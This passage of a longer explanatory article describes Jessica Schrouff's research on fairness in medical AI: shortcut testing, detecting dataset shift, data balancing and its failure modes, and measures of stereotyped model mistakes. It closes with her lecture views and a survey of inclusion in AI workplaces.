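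- With few patients it misses real shifts, so a negative result does not show that a variable is stable.

### Shortcut testing

A model may also be unfair because of what it learned at the first site. If most patients with a disease are old, the model may rely partly on signs of age. This is shortcut learning, and it is hard to diagnose because age raises the risk of many diseases, so the model may be right to use it.

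In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to tell whether a model's use of age is a shortcut. They count it as one if it makes the model less fair without making it much more accurate. Schrouff was the paper's last author.

The study began with a model that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Nobody had trained it to recognize age. Yet a simple predictor could estimate a patient's age from the model's internal activity with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a model trained specifically to predict age. The effusion model therefore encoded some information about age. Its error rates also varied with age, but these findings do not show that the encoded information caused the variation.

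To test this, the team gave the model a second task, predicting age. Rewarding success at this task during training makes the model encode age more strongly, while penalizing success makes it encode age less. They trained 125 models this way, with five random starts for each of 25 settings, and checked whether the models that encoded age more strongly were also less fair.

Models that retained less information about age were slightly fairer. The rank correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness was −0.22, where −1 would mean that every loss of age information made the model fairer. The team then removed patients from the training data until those with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, instead of three. This strengthened the correlation to −0.67. The correlation disappeared when the team instead matched the ages of the two groups.

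Comparing these datasets also showed that a model can encode age and still be fair. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, those trained on the matched data were almost perfectly fair, while those trained on the skewed data had an unfairness score 24 times as high. An auditor who measured only how well the models encoded age could not have distinguished the fair ones from the unfair ones.

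The team found a clearer shortcut in a model that detects an enlarged heart. Versions of the model that more strongly encoded whether a patient was Black or White were less fair, and some of the fairer versions were as accurate as the original.

Acne gave the opposite result. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, the skin model encoded age strongly, and it missed more cases in older people. Yet fairness did not clearly depend on how strongly the model encoded age. Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause, and suggested that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be less reliable. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the correlation for acne was −0.18, just short of statistical significance, and the correlation they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion was only slightly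 stronger, at −0.22. The method detects shortcuts but does not measure how much harm they do.

### What later work has added

Two later methods address weaknesses of the 2022 test. Harvineet Singh, whose earlier method had failed in the intensive-care case, has since worked on one that does not need a detailed causal graph. The method, described in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), first checks whether any sizeable subgroup of patients has lost more accuracy than a chosen limit. If so, it looks for a small set of variables whose changes could explain the loss. The result is closer to what a hospital needs to know, because many shifts are harmless. The method still requires outcomes from the new site, and it keeps every explanation that the data cannot rule out, so a small dataset may leave a long list.

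In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) use a method that needs no diagnoses from the new site. They estimate how common the disease is there from the model's outputs, resample the original images to match that rate, and compare them with the new site's images again. If the images still differ, something besides the disease rate has changed.

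Their results also cast doubt on one step of the 2022 test. Methods that look only at a diagnostic model's outputs detected a changed balance of men and women in chest X-rays less than 5% of the time. With 250 examinations, they detected a change of mammography scanner in 25% of trials, while nearly all the methods that compared richer descriptions of the images detected it in at least 80%. Schrouff and colleagues had compared photographs using a diagnostic model's outputs, so their test could easily miss a new camera. It did detect a difference in the Colombian photographs, so this weakness does not undermine that result.

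Compound shifts remain difficult. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, offer guarantees that hold for a wide range of group mixes, provided that nothing changes within the groups. They trained a model on income data from California and applied it to 11 other states. Its rate of positive predictions stayed closer to the target than that of rival methods but still drifted, which they attribute to differences between the states that do not quite fit the assumption. Their result agrees with the 2022 study, which they do not cite. *When Shift Happens* (2025), whose subtitle names confounding as the cause, cites the 2022 study.

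Researchers have also taken up shortcut testing. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes it as a way to distinguish whether a model encodes an attribute from whether it relies on it. The paper presents a method that works on trained models and shows where in an image the shortcut may lie. This method avoids training a family of models, but its evidence is only correlational, whereas Brown and colleagues deliberately changed what their models encoded. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which cites Brown and colleagues, extends the search to models that rely on several shortcuts at once.

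## Research at DeepMind on balancing data, and present work at GSK

In the shortcut-testing study, matching the ages of patients with and without effusion removed the link between age and unfairness. Researchers call this data balancing, which means resampling or reweighting training data so that the outcome no longer depends on a chosen attribute. This simple method sometimes does as well as much more complicated ones, but sometimes it fails. In a 2024 study, Schrouff and colleagues found that whether it works depends on the causal graph of the task, and that balancing can stop another remedy from working.

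### What balancing does to the data

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, divided as in this invented table.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group B | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A model could be right 80% of the time by predicting "positive" for everyone in group A and "negative" for everyone in group B. If the hospital keeps only 100 patients from each combination of group and outcome, both groups become 50% positive, and knowing a patient's group no longer helps predict the outcome. But this discards 600 of the 1,000 records.

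Reweighting avoids the loss. Each patient gets the weight

*P*(outcome) × *P*(group) / *P*(outcome and group)

For a positive patient in group A, this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625. For a positive patient in group B, it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5. Each of the four combinations then counts as 250 patients.

Balancing the outcomes alone would change nothing here, because half the patients are already positive. In other datasets, it can unbalance the sexes. Suppose a hospital has data on 100 ill women, 100 healthy women and 200 healthy men, so the sexes are equally represented. If it balances the outcomes by keeping only 100 of the 300 healthy patients, chosen at random, about two thirds of the remaining patients will be women.

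### When it works

Schrouff and colleagues want a model's average error to be as low as possible and to stay the same if the link between attribute and outcome changes in strength. To see when balancing achieves this, they divide the model's input into parts. In a photograph of a bear in the snow, the animal's shape depends on its species, the snow depends on the habitat, and the colour of the fur may depend on both. A model that identifies animals should use only the shape, or it may fail on a polar bear standing on grass.

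In theory, balancing is guaranteed to produce such a model if the original data meet two conditions:

- Among cases with the same outcome, the useful part of the input does not vary with the attribute.
- Among cases with the same attribute, the rest of the input gives no information about the outcome or the useful part.

Both conditions usually hold when the outcome causes the features and only a hidden common cause links the outcome to the attribute. Balancing may also work when they don't hold. But the guarantee assumes that training finds the best possible model. Even with balanced data, a real network may fail to separate the useful part of its input from the rest.

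The team tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model had to tell whether a digit was below 5. They replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, which was red for 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones. They then tested the model on images in which the colour was unrelated to the digit. The table gives the results for this task and the three that follow, with accuracy in percent. The equalized odds gap here is the average of the two differences in error rates, not their sum.

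| Task and training data | Accuracy, training conditions | Accuracy, link removed | Worst group, link removed | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 0.02 |
| Digits with a second attribute, balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 0.09 |
| Digits with mixed signals, balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| Reviews, only outcomes balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 | 0.54 |
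| Reviews, balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 | 0.06 |

On the basic digit task, balancing worked as the theory predicts. The model trained on unbalanced data relied on colour and did badly without it. The model trained on balanced data did equally well in both tests, and the team could not recover the colour from its internal activity.

### How it fails

Balancing data for one attribute can leave another correlated with the outcome. The team added a green cross to the left or right of each image, with its position linked to the digit, and balanced the data only for colour. The model learned to use the cross, so its accuracy fell when the cross's position no longer predicted the digit. Medical data often have this problem, since a patient's age, sex and ethnicity may all be correlated with the outcome and with one another.

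A feature can also mix the outcome with the attribute so thoroughly that balancing can't separate them. Suppose a blood test is positive for everyone who is ill and for everyone in group A. In the balanced data above, with 100 patients in each combination, 300 people test positive and 200 of them are ill. The best model gives everyone who tests positive a risk of two thirds, and everyone else a risk of zero. The average predicted risk is then 67% in group A, where everyone tests positive, and 33% in group B, where half do, even though half of each group is ill. The team built the same kind of mixture into the colour of the digit images, and the model trained on balanced data got every image in its worst group wrong.

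In the review task, where the features cause the outcome, a model predicts from an Amazon review's text whether readers marked it as helpful. The team added "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the" and used a hidden variable to link these suffixes to the outcome. Balancing made the model much fairer but also created a new link in the data.

In an invented example, there are 100 reviews with each suffix, half of them well written. Among those with "xxxx", which the hidden variable favours, readers mark 45 of the 50 good reviews and 25 of the 50 poor ones as helpful. Among those with "yyyy", they mark 25 good reviews and 5 poor ones as helpful. The smallest combination of suffix and outcome has 30 reviews, so balancing keeps 30 from each combination. Good reviews now make up about 40% of those with "xxxx" and 60% of those with "yyyy", so balancing has created a link between suffix and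 quality that was absent from the original data.

Schrouff and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% to balancing. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because part of the first model's score came from the suffixes. With the link removed, the balanced model scored slightly higher. The team's results from combining balancing with a second remedy are better evidence that balancing has a drawback.

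### Why two remedies can be worse than one

The second remedy, regularization, adds a penalty during training that discourages the model's predictions from varying with the attribute. The penalty applies to all predictions together when the features cause the outcome, and separately within each group of cases that share an outcome when the outcome causes the features.

For the reviews, the penalty worked well on the original data. At medium and high strengths, the model's accuracy hardly changed when the team varied the link between suffix and outcome. On balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy less stable, and overall accuracy was lower than with a similar penalty on the original data. This is because, as in the invented example, balancing links the suffix to quality, so a model can make its predictions independent of the suffix only by ignoring some information about quality.

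The penalty made little difference to the basic digit task, which balancing had already solved, but it greatly improved the worst group's accuracy when the colour mixed the two signals. With the green cross, it did worse than balancing alone and reduced the worst group's accuracy to the level of guessing, probably because the model stopped using the digit and used only the cross.

### Advice for developers

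Schrouff and colleagues advise developers to draw the causal graph before choosing a remedy, rather than balancing data by default. If the features cause the outcome, developers should use the penalty without balancing first. They should also use the penalty if a feature mixes the two signals. If other attributes are involved, they need a method that handles several at once.

Developers often don't know the graph, so the team also tried to diagnose a failure without it. They trained models to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. About 7% of the men have blond hair, compared with half of the others. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4% and cut the equalized odds gap from 0.243 to 0.125, but overall accuracy was much higher, at 83.9%.

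The team first considered whether the network had learned a poor description of the images. Training it beforehand on a large general collection raised its accuracy on the worst group to 72.6% but barely changed the equalized odds gap (0.111), so they looked for another cause. They then trained a model on the original data with the penalty, which reduced the gap to 0.001, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 14.6%. Because this pattern resembled the green-cross task, they concluded that another attribute was probably interfering. They could not identify it, and nobody can check the diagnosis without a known graph. The result also shows that a small equalized odds gap doesn't guarantee a good model, since a model can achieve one by performing badly on both groups.

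The method needs a record of the attribute for each training case, and the experiments cover only attributes and outcomes with two values. None of the experiments uses medical data, but Schrouff presented the work to medical imaging researchers at a London symposium on 30 June 2025, according to the schedule in FAIMI's *Fairness of AI in Medical Imaging* (2025).

### Measuring the kind of mistake

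Most fairness measures treat every wrong answer alike, so they can miss stereotyped mistakes. In *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes*, Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to detect them. For example, suppose a model that names people's occupations from photographs recognizes 90 of 100 female doctors and 90 of 100 male doctors. It is equally accurate for both groups, but its mistakes are stereotyped if it calls the other ten women nurses and the other ten men surgeons.

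For each true occupation, they count the model's answers for women and for men and calculate Cramér's V, a standard measure of association:

*V* = √(*χ*² / (*N* × *DF*))

Here *χ*² measures how far the counts are from those expected if gender made no difference, *N* is the number of people, and *DF* adjusts for the size of the table and equals 1 when there are two groups. *V* ranges from 0, for no association, to 1. In the example, *χ*² is 20 and *N* is 200, so *V* is about 0.32. If the model had labelled five women and five men as nurses, and five women and five men as surgeons, *V* would be 0.

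The team tested the measure on computer-generated shapes. When they removed all the green examples of one shape from the training data, *V* was about 0.70 for that shape and below 0.04 for the other two. With equalized odds and demographic parity, the problem appeared across the shapes the model had confused.

They then tested three models from the BLIP-2 family, which answer questions about images in free text. One recognized writers with an accuracy gap of 0.6 percentage points, but *V* was 0.26, so its mistakes still depended on gender. For nurses, *V* was 0.73. Of two otherwise similar models, the larger showed more bias. The third, whose language component had extra training in following instructions, showed the least. This is weak evidence that such training reduces bias, because the language component itself was also different. The test images came from an image generator, whose output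 may also be stereotyped.

To compare whole models, Albuquerque and colleagues combine the values for all classes into one score, SkewSize. It measures the skewness of the values and is high when most are small and only a few are large. But skewness does not change if every value rises by the same amount. A model with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 would get the same score as one with 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, although the second is far more biased. The values for individual classes are therefore more informative than the overall score. The team recommends using SkewSize alongside accuracy.

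### Responsible AI at GSK

GSK's *Our position on Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), published while Schrouff was still at DeepMind, describes research and development as one of the greatest opportunities for AI in the drug industry. Regulation is still developing, so companies such as GSK rely partly on voluntary standards, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. *Robust AI governance as a path to organisational resilience*, from the British technology trade body techUK, explains that companies apply such standards through governance boards, review bodies and documentation.

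GSK's job advertisements give a better idea of the responsible AI team's work, which combines engineering, policy and governance. GSK also sponsors fellows in AI ethics and safety at Stanford and the University of Adelaide. In *AI/ML Engineer, Responsible AI*, GSK asks for a researcher who has published new methods, preferably on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) and their evaluation. In the November version, *AI/ML Engineer, Responsible AI* (2025), it asks for experience with generative AI. The advertisements describe the team's work, not Schrouff's own projects, but they suggest that the team has moved well beyond the classifiers she studied at Google.

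### Her views on fairness

In her lecture, Schrouff argues that bias can enter at every stage of developing and using a medical model. It starts in society, where some people cannot get screened and clinical studies leave out some groups. The data may then contain too few of these patients, or mislabel them. Developers add more bias through the measure they choose, the way they train the model and even the random numbers that start the training. After release, doctors may follow the model's advice for some patients and ignore it for others. These biases affect one another, so correcting the model alone may not make care fair.

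She also distinguishes fairness from equity, using charts of three groups' outcomes now and with AI. The difference matters because a model can perform equally well for everyone and still leave an existing health gap unchanged. If a disease kills 10% of patients in one group and 20% in another, and a new model saves one in a hundred patients in both, the gap is still 10 points.

In her slides, Schrouff asks whether a health service with a model that works well only for some people should wait until it can estimate the effect on patients and equity, or use the model for some groups first. She doesn't answer the question, but she cites a paper by Vandersluis and Savulescu on the second option. Robert Vandersluis is one of her GSK colleagues. In *AI has already transformed medical innovation*, Branson, Vandersluis and England argue that fear should not stop people from using AI responsibly.

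She acknowledges that most fairness methods assume supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and consider one sensitive attribute at a time. They are also hard to use at scale because developers often lack data on people's attributes. She still thinks they can help with newer systems, because they provide measures and compare whole distributions of outputs instead of single answers. Her suggestions for research include long-term effects, biases that compound one another, and bias in language models, in systems that look up documents before answering, and in AI agents. One slide lists alignment and safety beside fairness as parts of trustworthy AI, but the lecture is about fairness.

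### A survey of workplaces in AI

Schrouff ends the lecture by arguing that diverse and inclusive teams produce better responsible AI. As a volunteer for Women in Machine Learning, she has also helped study how inclusive those teams are. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, with up to 55 questions on topics such as belonging, pay, misconduct and disability. Of 1,260 participants, 796 completed it, 56% of them in academia and 44% in industry.

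Most answers were favourable. About 66% of respondents had never considered leaving their employer over diversity and inclusion, while 19% considered it at least several times a year. But 384 of the 796 respondents had experienced microaggressions (subtle everyday discrimination). Women, people of minority genders and disabled people reported worse experiences overall. Of the 92 respondents with a disability or chronic condition, 46% did not feel comfortable discussing their difficulties with their employer, and 41% were not confident that they could ask for adjustments without harming their career.

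These figures do not represent the AI workforce as a whole. The organisers recruited mainly through groups for under-represented people and at the NeurIPS conference, and 61% of respondents were women, compared with about 22% of the field. Most worked in North America or Europe. The many White women in the sample also made racial differences harder to see, because women reported worse experiences than men whatever their race. Comparisons within the sample are more useful than the totals, although people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

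The organisers had hoped to help people compare employers, but only Google DeepMind (67 respondents), Google (42) and Apple (30) had enough responses to report. DeepMind's results were slightly better than those of other employers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

On Bluesky, Schrouff took the results to show that "representation is not enough for an inclusive workplace experience". The survey shows that people from under-represented groups can get jobs in AI and still be treated worse, but it did not compare more and less diverse workplaces or examine the models that their teams built. Abdulsalam and colleagues hope to partner with companies and universities to repeat the survey and track whether diversity programmes work.
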